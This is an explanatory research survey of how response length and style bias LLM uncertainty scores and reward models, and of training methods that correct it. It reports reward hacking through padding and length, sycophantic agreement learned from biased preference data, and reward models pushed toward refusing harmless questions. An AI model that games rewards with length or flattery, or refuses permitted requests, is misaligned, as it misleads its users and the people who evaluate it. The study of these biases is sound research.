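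One way to test whether length alone affects an uncertainty score is to insert filler text between a question and its answer, leaving both unchanged. Neither difficulty nor correctness could then explain a change in the score. Among ordinary responses, longer ones are more often wrong, so a score that rises with length may reflect either length itself or the higher error rate.

Suppose an uncertainty score rises by 0.5 for every 1,000 extra tokens in ordinary responses, but by 0.2 for every 1,000 tokens of padding. A regression would subtract the full 0.5. The experiment suggests that 0.2 comes from the extra tokens and the other 0.3 from whatever else distinguishes long responses, including real mistakes. This split depends on the padding, because a counting sequence is easy to predict and less predictable filler would affect token probabilities differently. Padding is therefore better for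 showing that a score depends on length than for calculating an exact correction.

Braun and colleagues designed their own uncertainty score, U-Lens, with this problem in mind. It covers four kinds of doubt: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each kind, they find the directions in the model's hidden states that correspond to words expressing doubt and words expressing certainty, then subtract the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction to get an axis. The score is how strongly the hidden state points towards doubt on these axes, multiplied by the average entropy of the reasoning.

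The method limits the influence of length by reading the hidden state only at the end of the thinking, instead of adding up values over the trace, and by averaging entropy instead of summing it. It also needs no correctness labels, so it cannot learn from training data that wrong answers are long. Its results may still depend on length, because the final hidden state can carry information about how long the trace was, and average entropy can drift towards that of predictable filler.

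The researchers tested the score with and without length controls, and in both cases it outperformed established methods across three reasoning models and four benchmarks. They also pushed hidden states along the doubt axes, which made the model hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions. This shows that the axes affect how the model expresses doubt. The intervention does not test the influence of length, because it changes the hidden state rather than the amount of text.

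The study of hidden reasoning shows that changing how responses are produced can correct a problem before any regression. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B kept reasoning when told not to, writing 575 tokens on average. To get a true answer-only condition, the researchers began its response with a short, completed thought. When they did this only for the answer-only prompt, simple arithmetic scored higher (2.146) than grade-school maths (1.018), the reverse of the expected order. Using the same opening for the neutral prompt as well changed the scores to 1.174 and 2.372.

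The order was now plausible, but arithmetic still scored well above zero and fell to 0.392 only after the length adjustment. The experiment removed a format difference that regression could not have identified, and the regression then adjusted for the remaining differences in length.

A similar experiment could help settle the dispute over hedging words. Researchers could block a model from writing words such as "wait" without limiting the length of its reasoning, then compare accuracy and length with ordinary runs. If both stayed the same, hedging would be a by-product of long reasoning. If responses became shorter and accuracy changed, the words would be part of what leads the model to check its work, and controlling for length would have removed a real effect.

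## How much of a reward margin length and style explain

Unlike the signals in the previous section, which score one response at a time, a reward margin compares two responses to the same prompt. The prompt's difficulty alone therefore cannot produce a margin, but a difference in length or style can. Published estimates of how much of the margin length explains range from almost none to almost all, partly because reward models have changed since 2023 and partly because "explained by length" can refer to two different calculations.

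### How a length difference becomes reward

Any feature that widens the margin lowers the pairwise loss, and length is no exception. The arithmetic is simplest for a model that sees nothing but length and gives a response of $L$ tokens the reward $bL$. If the preferred response is $\Delta L$ tokens longer than the rejected one, the margin is $b\,\Delta L$, and the loss changes with $b$ at the rate

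$$-\big(1-\sigma(b\,\Delta L)\big)\,\Delta L.$$

When $b$ is 0, this is $-\Delta L/2$. The first training step therefore raises $b$ if the preferred responses are longer on average and lowers it if they are shorter.

How far $b$ rises depends on how often the longer response wins. If every pair differs by 100 tokens and the longer response wins in a share $p$ of them, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(100b) = p$. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this share in three sets of preference data. It was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people chose between long answers to questions, 59.6% in data from Stack Exchange, where votes decided between technical answers, and 63.1% in RLCD, where a language model wrote good and bad replies on request. With these shares, the loss is lowest at margins of only 0.23, 0.39 and 0.54 in favour of the longer response.

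The scores from reward models trained on these data nevertheless correlated strongly with length. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. A correlation can be high even when the slope is small, if the model has learned little else that affects the score. The WebGPT model, which had the highest correlation, agreed with only 61.5% of the human preferences in its test data.

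Singhal and colleagues also followed the margin of each training pair over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed near zero, but the large ones followed the pattern that a reward for length would produce. The preferred response was usually the longer one when the margin was large and positive, and the shorter one when it was large and negative, meaning the model had confidently chosen the wrong response.

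### Two meanings of "explained"

To measure the role of length in a trained model, an analyst can regress the margin $\Delta R$ on the length difference:

$$\Delta R = a + b\,\Delta L + e.$$

The constant $a$ is the predicted margin for two responses of equal length, and $e$ is the actual margin minus the predicted margin.

Suppose the mean margin is 1.2, the preferred response is 150 tokens longer on average, and the slope is 0.004 per token. Length then contributes $0.004 \times 150 = 0.6$, or half of the mean margin. If the standard deviation is 2 for the margins and 150 tokens for the length differences, the correlation between margin and length difference is 0.3, and length explains only 9% of the variance in the margins.

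The 50% is length's share of the average margin, and the 9% is its share of the variance in margins across pairs. The two can differ even more. If every preferred response were 150 tokens longer than the rejected one, length would explain none of the variance, though it might account for the whole mean. The regression also could not estimate the slope. If preferred and rejected responses had the same average length, length would contribute nothing to the mean but could still explain most of the variance.

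Neither figure measures how many preferences depend on length. If the invented margins are normally distributed, the preferred response scores higher in 73% of pairs. Subtracting $b\,\Delta L$ from each margin leaves a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.91, which lowers that share to 62%. Length would then account for nearly half of the model's lead over the 50% expected by chance, even though it explains only 9% of the variance in the margins.

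The order of subtraction also matters. In the same data, subtracting the two responses in random order, regardless of preference label, raises the correlation from 0.3 to 0.55 and the explained variance from 9% to 30%, because the preferred responses are longer and also score higher for other reasons. Subtracting the rejected response from the preferred one, with a constant in the regression, holds the preference label fixed. Correlations between reward and length among unlabelled responses to one prompt do not hold it fixed, so differences in quality can be mistaken for an effect of length.

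### Reward gains in 2023

Singhal and colleagues applied the first meaning, the share of an average, to the reward that language models gained in training. They used PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models to get higher scores from the three reward models. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

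To separate the effect of length, they sorted the responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide. They measured the gain in reward within each bin and averaged these gains, giving more weight to bins with more responses.

| Setting | Total gain in reward | Gain at similar length | Share left at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
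| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% estimate for WebGPT is uncertain, because few responses from before training were as long as those from after it. With a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, the lengths overlapped more, and the share rose to 15%. On Stack Exchange, the responses were already near the length limit before training, so there was less room to gain reward by making them longer.

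The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that used only length. For a response of $L$ tokens and a target of $L^*$ tokens, the reward was $1 - |L/L^* - 1|$, which is highest at the target. A panel of language models simulating annotators compared the resulting responses with the original model's.

| Setting | Trained on the learned reward | Trained on length alone | Longest of 8 untrained responses |
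|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length formula reproduced nearly all of the improvement in win rate, but training for length evidently changed more than length. The last column is evidence that the annotators did not simply like long answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight untrained responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the responses of the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%.

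Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for departing from the original model prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target with more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the answers were longer, but the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

### Correlations in current reward models

The scores of newer reward models correlate much less with length. Fein and colleagues measured this correlation in five models, of which DeBERTa is the oldest. The first column of figures gives rank correlations on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, with all prompts pooled. The other two columns give the average ordinary correlation among 64 responses to the same prompt.

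| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled | Chat, same prompt | Grade-school maths, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |

The same-prompt columns are the relevant ones because pooling mixes in differences between prompts, which cannot contribute to a margin. For the four newer models, the same-prompt correlations lie between −0.061 and 0.134, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the 2023 experiments. The gap is large, although the responses and base models also differ between the two sets of results.

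A correction can also reduce the pooled correlation without reducing the same-prompt correlation. Huang and colleagues fit a local regression to pooled rewards, which lowered the average size of the pooled correlation on chat prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. The average size of the same-prompt correlation was 0.10 without the correction and 0.116 with it.

Length can have an effect even when its average correlation across prompts is near zero. If the correlation were 0.5 for half of the prompts and −0.5 for the rest, the average would be 0, but length would explain 25% of the variance within every prompt. Averaging the squared correlations would reveal this.

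The square of a rank correlation is the share of variance explained in the ranks, which can differ from the share explained in the rewards. For example, suppose four responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The longer response always has the higher reward, so the rank correlation and its square are both 1, but a straight line explains only 78% of the variance in the rewards. Squaring DeBERTa's 0.611 gives 37%, which is also a share of the variance in ranks. The size of a reward margin depends on the actual reward values, which ranks don't preserve.

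A model's rewards can correlate with length even when there is almost no mean margin for length to explain. DeBERTa's rewards followed length more closely than those of any other model, but its mean margin on RewardBench 2 was 0.005, barely distinguishable from zero.

Fein and colleagues studied style in a similar way. For each of ten language models, they measured how typical a response was of that model by taking the average log-probability per byte that the model gave the text and subtracting the median for the other nine. Across 4,800 responses to chat prompts, the rank correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. The highest correlation was 0.37, between how typical a response was of Qwen2.5-7B and the reward it received from Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Squaring these correlations, as the researchers do for a rough guide, suggests that the measure explains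 about 1% of the variance in ranks on average and 14% in the highest case.

They conclude that rewards partly depend on familiar styles. However, all five reward models, including two built on Llama and one on DeBERTa, gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. Such text may have been better on average, in which case some of the correlation reflects quality.

### Margins on different scales

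Raw slopes, such as 0.004 per token, cannot be compared between reward models because each model has its own scale. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested Skywork-Llama-8B on 799 pairs of advice responses, one sound and one harmful. The sound response scored 37.1 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 13.3.

They then trained the model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer answer won. Afterwards, the sound response still scored higher in about 90% of the test pairs, but its average lead fell to 3.0, with a standard deviation of 2.3. If length contributed 0.6 to the margin, that would be 1.6% of the average lead before this training and 20% of the average lead after it. Dividing each slope by the standard deviation of the model's margins makes comparisons fairer.

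The researchers had instructed a language model to match the harmful and sound responses in length and hedging. If the matching worked, the average lead of 37.1 shows that a reward model can produce very large margins even when the responses differ little in length.

A reward model's weak dependence on length can still have a large effect on the data it selects. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used Skywork-Llama-8B to score several responses to each prompt, then took the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, which gave 30,000 training pairs.

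The effect on length is easy to estimate. If length rises linearly with reward among the responses to a prompt, the preferred response is longer on average by

$$\rho \cdot \mathrm{sd}(L) \cdot g,$$

where $\rho$ is the same-prompt correlation and $g$ is the expected distance between the highest and lowest reward, in standard deviations. With eight responses and normally distributed rewards, $g$ is about 2.85. Fein and colleagues' correlation of 0.134 for this reward model on chat prompts would then make the preferred response longer by 0.38 standard deviations, or about 115 tokens if the standard deviation is 300. Length would explain less than 2% of the variance in the rewards, yet the next model would learn from pairs with a clear difference in average length.

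### Why shares depend on the order of entry

Long responses often contain more lists, facts and caveats. Because these features are correlated with length, the share of variance in the reward margin attributed to length depends on which features entered the regression before it.

Suppose that reward has a correlation of 0.5 with length and 0.4 with the number of lists, and that length and the number of lists have a correlation of 0.6. Together they explain 26.6% of the variance in reward. If length enters the regression first, it explains 25% and lists add 1.6%. If lists enter first, they explain 16% and length adds 10.6%. Length's share therefore depends on the order, and the 14.4% difference between its two shares is variance that either feature can predict. Averaging over both orders gives 17.8% for length and 8.8% for lists, but this does not show which feature affects the reward.

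Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed human ratings of 29,347 responses from 21 language models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and a participant rated the answers from 1 to 100. They compared answers within a conversation and controlled for the model and each answer's position on the screen.

Of twelve measured features, length had the strongest association with the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in log word count was associated with ratings 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 for similarity to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower.

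The researchers designed seven of the twelve features to match qualities that participants rated in a survey, such as relevance and coherence. The other five, including length, did not appear in the survey. The model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variance within conversations. Adding the seven survey features raised this to 22.6%, adding the other five instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%. The five features that include length therefore add 3.6 percentage points before the survey features are included and 3.0 after. The 19.5% may already include some of the effect of length, because some models usually write more than others.

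Length, at 5.56 points, can be the strongest measured feature even though most of the variation in ratings remains unexplained. Participants seem to have had real preferences about length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. On average, participants judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, but it isn't clear from the data whether they were right. Half of the answers had no more than 57 words, and at that length a few more sentences may add something useful.

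The order in which predictors enter a regression matters even more when one of them is another judge's score. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used a prompted language model as the reward source. It predicted how satisfied a user would be, including users who wanted encouragement for a harmful plan or agreement with their political views. A second judge scored how far each response gave such users what they wanted. The researchers regressed the reward on this harm score, then added nine text features, including length, number of questions and frequency of cautious phrases.

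| Type of conversation | Variance explained by harm score | With text features | Added by text features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions | 65.2% | 69.8% | 4.7 points |
| Advice on risky behaviour | 29.1% | 47.7% | 18.6 points |
| Therapy | 5.4% | 24.1% | 18.8 points |

Because the harm score entered first, it got credit for all the variation it shared with the text features. The features might explain more if they entered first. But the researchers devised the features after looking at responses whose reward differed most from the harm score, which may make the features look more useful than they would on new data. They don't report separately how much of the variation length explains. In the two kinds of advice conversation, cautious phrases had the strongest effect of any text feature, and they lowered the reward.

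The share of variance explained depends on the sample of responses as well as the reward, so the low figure for therapy does not prove that the reward ignored harm. Eshuijs and colleagues note that the models wrote fewer harmful responses there, and a score that hardly varies cannot explain much variance.

### Rewriting a response to change one attribute

An experiment avoids having to divide shared variation among correlated features. If a program could lengthen a response without changing anything else, the resulting change in reward would be the effect of length. Language models can rewrite responses on request, but they also make unrequested changes.

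Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting each response twice. To measure the effect of length on a long response $y$, a language model first shortens it to $y'$ and then lengthens $y'$ again to $y''$. The estimate is

$$R(y'') - R(y')$$

instead of $R(y) - R(y')$. Both $y'$ and $y''$ have gone through the rewriting model, so its habits should affect both and cancel out. For a short response, the model lengthens first and shortens second. The average over all responses is the estimated effect.

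One of their examples shows why the second rewrite helps. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel, but it also corrected the errors. One review's reward was −7.6 originally and −5.6 after each rewrite. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives a plausible effect of 0. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the estimates from one rewrite and from no rewrites moved away from zero.

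They ran a similar test for length, using a classifier that scores whether a film review is positive. Length should hardly affect its scores. As they selected reviews so that more of the long ones were positive, a simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models of the time, the estimated effects of length were much smaller than simple comparisons suggested. One of these models, from the company NCSOFT, was meant to correct an earlier model's length bias, but by the new estimate it improved on that model less than it had seemed to. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how researchers measured it. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice for the method cost only about 60 dollars.

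The cancellation assumes that unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the reward adds to the effect of the attribute. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A model may add examples when it lengthens a text and delete them when it shortens one, so the estimate includes the effects of any such changes along with the effect of length. The average can also hide a difference between short and long starting texts, since adding detail to a terse answer may raise the reward more than trimming a long one lowers it.

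### From chat to mathematics

Preferred responses tend to be longer in chat data, but right answers tend to be shorter in competition mathematics, so length's share of the reward margin can be negative. Suppose that the mean margin between right and wrong solutions is again 1.2, but the right solution is 150 tokens shorter. If the reward model still adds 0.004 per token, length contributes −0.6 and everything else contributes 1.8. Length's share of the mean margin is then −50%: the model scores right solutions higher on average even though it rewards length. If the model instead subtracts 0.004 per token, length contributes +0.6. Contributions are easier to interpret here in units of reward than as percentages.

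Fein and colleagues' test with concise and wordy answers to grade-school maths questions roughly indicates the size of such contributions. The first two columns of figures show how often each version of the correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one. The last column estimates the change in the mean margin from these percentages, assuming that margins are normally distributed with the same spread in both comparisons.

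| Reward model | Similar length | Wordy correct answer | Estimated change in mean margin (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +1.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −0.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −0.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −0.2 |

For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the wordy version lost about four-fifths of the margin. Yet this model's rewards correlated with length at 0.369 on RewardBench 2 and at only 0.030 among answers to the same maths question. The model therefore appears to favour long responses on a chat benchmark, to respond little to length in ordinary maths answers, and to penalise verbosity in the rewriting test.

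These results can all be true. The wordy answers were nearly three times as long as the originals, so they may lie outside the range of ordinary answers. Among ordinary answers, if the wrong ones are longer, their lower rewards could also hide a slight preference for length.

The rewriting test also has a weakness, because it compares originals with single rewrites. The 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the wordy versions may have introduced mistakes or awkward phrasing, and a reward model should give these lower scores. Shortening the wordy versions again and comparing the two rewrites, as Reber and colleagues do, would remove some of this error.

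Rewriting a solution to change its length can also change whether it is correct. A longer version has more room for arithmetic mistakes, and a shorter one may leave out a necessary step, so the unwanted changes would depend on the direction of the rewrite. A study of reasoning would need to check every rewrite for correctness, step by step if possible, before using the difference in reward.

The direction of the effect also varies with the type of reward model, since the process reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested scored lengthened steps higher. A slope measured on whole solutions is therefore weak evidence of how a process reward model treats a long step.

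Length may not be the main cause of a reward model's mistakes, even when its rewards clearly correlate with length. When Fein and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers to grade-school maths questions, DeBERTa's choices were right 32.8% of the time, compared with 65.8% to 71.9% for the newer models. Removing a direction associated with length from DeBERTa's hidden states reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.297 to −0.005. Accuracy rose only to 36.4%, so most of DeBERTa's disadvantage must have had other causes.

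None of the studies described here regresses the reward margin between right and wrong solutions on the difference in their lengths. Fein and colleagues report accuracies and correlations for mathematics, PiKa contains no mathematics or code, and the other measurements concern conversation, advice and general questions. The effect of length could also be different for code, because a correct program may need extra lines to handle unusual inputs, while extra commentary does not affect whether the tests pass. Measuring program length and explanation length separately would distinguish these two cases.

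## Training reward models to ignore length

Regression can correct the scores of a finished reward model, but developers can also change the model itself by adding a term to its training loss, reweighting the training pairs, or editing its hidden states. Most of these methods are based on the premise that two equally correct responses should get the same reward regardless of length, though in practice they often enforce a cruder condition.

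### Penalising correlation with length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced ODIN, an early method of this kind, in 2024. It uses ordinary preference data to train a reward model with two output heads on the same hidden state. The sum of the two heads' scores is trained to predict which response people prefer, while extra loss terms push one head's score to correlate with length and the other's not to. After training, developers discard the length head and use the other head's score as the reward.

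This penalty, like a straight-line regression, misses curved relations between length and reward. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens get rewards of 1, 2 and 1, the correlation is zero and the penalty has no effect.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore learn the shape of the relation. They first train an ordinary reward model $r$. Then a small network $f$, which receives nothing but the length of a response, learns to predict the reward by maximising $|\rho(r, f)|$, the absolute correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards. From then on the two models take turns, eight training steps each. The reward model minimises

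$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} + |\rho(r, f)|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}$ is the usual pairwise loss. In the three-response example, $f$ can learn the hump and predict the rewards perfectly, so the penalty is at its maximum.

The researchers trained on conversations and split the test pairs by which response was longer. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Base model and method | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Rejected response longer |
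|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitting | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| Gemma2-9B, bias fitting | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

Bias fitting hardly changed overall accuracy. It mostly reduced errors on pairs where length had misled the model and added errors on pairs where length had helped it. The corrected rewards were still more useful for selecting responses. When Zhao and colleagues used them to pick the best of eight, the length-controlled win rate against the starting model rose from 68.3% to 72.6% for Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% for Gemma. ODIN reached 71.4% for Qwen and 63.5% for Gemma.

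The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore be too weak for short responses or too strong for long ones. But the selected responses averaged fewer than 200 tokens, so the curve is weak evidence about reasoning traces of several thousand tokens.

### What zero dependence leaves out

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a stricter goal, counterfactual invariance, which means that a response's reward should stay the same if only its length changes. Pairs of responses that differ only in length are hard to produce, so they instead require rewards to have the same distribution at every length, which invariance implies under their causal assumptions.

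They sort responses into length bins and train the reward model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}),$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, compares the averages of many smooth functions of the reward. It can therefore detect two bins with the same mean reward but a different spread, which a correlation would miss.

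The condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient, as the researchers acknowledge, and it can even work against invariance. Suppose that long responses in some dataset really are better, with an average quality of 2 against 1 for short ones. A reward equal to quality would violate the condition because long responses would score higher, while a reward equal to quality minus one point for every long response could satisfy it. But padding a short response until it counted as long would then lower its reward by one point, because the model would have learned to penalise length to offset its correlation with quality.

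The correlation penalties in ODIN and bias fitting have the same weakness. In competition mathematics, where correct solutions are usually shorter, a reward uncorrelated with length would have to give long solutions a bonus.

A second version of the method reduces this problem by applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses. Length can then differ between the two groups without being penalized, which comes closer to holding correctness fixed. The clearest comparison of the two versions concerns flattery, and uses a dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." came before the preferred answer in 80% of pairs. Language models were then trained on the resulting rewards. With an ordinary reward model, for 93% of test prompts, all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase. The overall penalty reduced this to 63%, and the separate penalties to 20%.

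The separate penalties were not always better than the overall penalty. In a test on film reviews, the training data linked positive ratings to a topic such as music. Average accuracy on reviews without that topic was 74% with an ordinary reward model, 88% with the overall penalty and 61% with the separate penalties.

For length itself, both versions gave higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. When 50 responses to each prompt were ranked by reward, a stronger penalty moved shorter responses towards the top. A reward unrelated to length would give the same average length at every rank, so a strong enough penalty could replace a preference for long responses with one for short ones. It is hard to tell how strong a penalty would do this, because the prompts were general instructions without correctness labels.

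### CoLD: correcting the score of each step

In mathematics, the most direct attempt is CoLD, which Zheng and colleagues designed for process reward models. Of the two paths in their causal diagram, they want to keep the one through correctness and subtract the one through length:

$$P(\text{correctness}, \text{length}) - P(\text{no content}, \text{length}).$$

The second term is the score that a step of this length would get if it contained no reasoning. Nobody can observe such a step, so CoLD estimates the term in two ways.

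One of the two length corrections is a fixed penalty of $\alpha$ per token. The other is a bias estimator, a small language model that reads a scrambled version of the step. The scrambling shifts each token's number in the vocabulary by a random amount of up to five, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the token count. Without it, accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 49.2% to 47.2%, presumably because the estimator picked up some information about the reasoning, which was then lost when its output was subtracted.

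In joint training, the reward model $r$ and the estimator $b$ minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda_r\,\rho(r,\ell)^2 - \lambda_b\,\rho(b,\ell)^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the step and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}$ measures how well the product $r\,\sigma(b)$ predicts the step labels. The reward model loses its correlation with length while the estimator gains one, much like the two heads in ODIN. When the model is in use, the corrected score is

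$$r\,\sigma(b) - c\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\ell = -\sigma(b)\,(c - r) - \alpha\ell.$$

Setting $c = 1.1$, which worked well in general, keeps $c - r$ positive, so a higher $\sigma(b)$ lowers the score. If padding a step raises $r$ from 0.90 to 0.95 and $\sigma(b)$ from 0.30 to 0.40, the first part of the corrected score is −0.06 before and after padding, so the gain from padding disappears.

This depends on the direction of the correlation and the value of $c$. The loss rewards a strong correlation between the estimator and length in either direction, but the correction works as intended only if $b$ rises with length. For one of the three models that wrote the solutions, the best value of $c$ was 0.7. At that value, any step with an $r$ above 0.7 gains from a higher $\sigma(b)$, so the estimator would raise the scores of long steps that already have a high $r$.

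To test how the reward model selects solutions, the researchers gave it 16 for each problem. Eight were originals and eight were copies lengthened by repeating steps or rewriting them at greater length. People checked 300 of the lengthened passages and judged that 95.3% had kept their meaning. These are the results for Llama-3-70B's solutions on MATH-500, with the average length of the chosen solution in tokens.

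| Joint training | Bias estimator | Length penalty | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 44.8% | 556 |
| no | no | yes | 44.8% | 495 |
| no | yes | no | 44.8% | 525 |
| no | yes | yes | 48.0% | 370 |
| yes | yes | no | 48.2% | 495 |
| yes | yes | yes | 49.2% | 313 |

The penalty alone and joint training without the penalty both led to solutions of about 495 tokens, but only joint training raised accuracy, so choosing shorter solutions cannot explain the whole gain. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can reduce accuracy, but they report two figures for that setting, 44.8% and 43.2%, and the conclusion rests largely on the lower one. Their average over both datasets is consistent with 44.8%, not 43.2%.

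The lengthened copies exaggerate the savings in length, because a verifier that only switched from a doubled solution to its original would halve the length without changing any answers. The gain in accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the solutions. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points (22 of 500 problems) with Llama-3-70B, but by only one problem and five problems with the two weaker models. With Qwen3-Next-80B, a much stronger model, it rose from 85.2% to 90.4%.

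Developers can also leave an existing process reward model unchanged and train only the estimator, which took about three hours on one consumer graphics card. This usually helped, but when EurusPRM-Stage1 judged solutions by MetaMath-Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 42.0% on MATH-500 and from 65.4% to 64.8% on GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school problems.

CoLD does not seem to harm step scoring. On ProcessBench, it reached an average F1 of 60.9, compared with 56.5 for a model of the same size with similar training data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction, since it leaves out the researchers' own uncorrected model.

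### Reweighting the training pairs

If a reward model learns to favour length from its training data, changing the data may be a more direct remedy. R-AIRL adds damaged copies of expert solutions, and PRISM builds pairs of steps that share a position. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) keeps the existing pairs and changes only how much each pair counts.

The reward model started from Gemma 2 9B and was trained on 74,508 preference pairs. Its bias was measured on RM-Bench, which contains each right and wrong answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. On the Easy split, the right answer has the richer style. On the Normal split, both answers have the same style. On the Hard split, the wrong answer has the richer style, so a model biased toward long, formatted text will often choose it.

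The next step is to estimate how each training pair affects these splits. The researchers sample many slightly different versions of the trained model's weights. If the versions that fit a certain pair well also tend to do well on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The measure of this effect is the pair's susceptibility,

$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi,\ \ell_z - L\big),$$

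where $\phi$ is the loss on a split, $\ell_z$ the loss on pair $z$ and $L$ the average training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should reduce the loss on the split.

The researchers then specify a target, here a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard, and solve for the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should produce it. For about 5% of the pairs, the calculated weight is negative, so they swap the preferred and rejected responses. They then train a new model with the new weights.

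The table gives percentage accuracies, averaged over five training runs. The last row is for a more detailed target with separate losses for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

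With the three-loss target, accuracy rises by 14.2 points on Hard and falls by almost as much, 14.0 points, on Easy. A rough calculation explains this if we assume that margins between right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread on every split. The original accuracies then correspond to mean margins of 1.16 standard deviations on Easy, 0.54 on Normal and −0.19 on Hard, so style adds or subtracts about 0.67. After reweighting, the mean margins are 0.63, 0.50 and 0.17, and style adds or subtracts only about 0.23. Reweighting removed roughly two-thirds of the effect of style but did not make the model better at judging answers, since the margin at equal style fell slightly.

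For comparison, the researchers changed the weights by about the same overall amount, but based only on the difference in length. This overcorrected the model, which went from favoring rich answers to favoring plain ones. Its accuracy ended up higher on Hard than on Easy, and its RewardBench 2 accuracy fell much further.

The difference in length between a pair's two responses is evidently a poor guide to what a reward model learns from the pair. The calculated weights correlated only weakly with the difference in word count (−0.23), so length explains about 5% of their variance. In many pairs the longer response wins because it is better, so reducing the weight of every pair that the longer response wins also removes information about quality.

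Even the calculated weights had this problem in places. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response answers the question and the wrong one refuses. On the Easy split of these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. These pairs had received an average weight of 0.27, and more than a quarter had their preferred and rejected responses swapped. Resetting their weights to 1 cut the fall from 44 points to 13 and left the gain on Hard intact.

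In mathematics, Hard accuracy rose from 21.4% to 35.2%, while Easy accuracy fell from 88.7% to 77.3% and Normal accuracy from 60.6% to 58.4%. Code accuracy hardly changed on any split.

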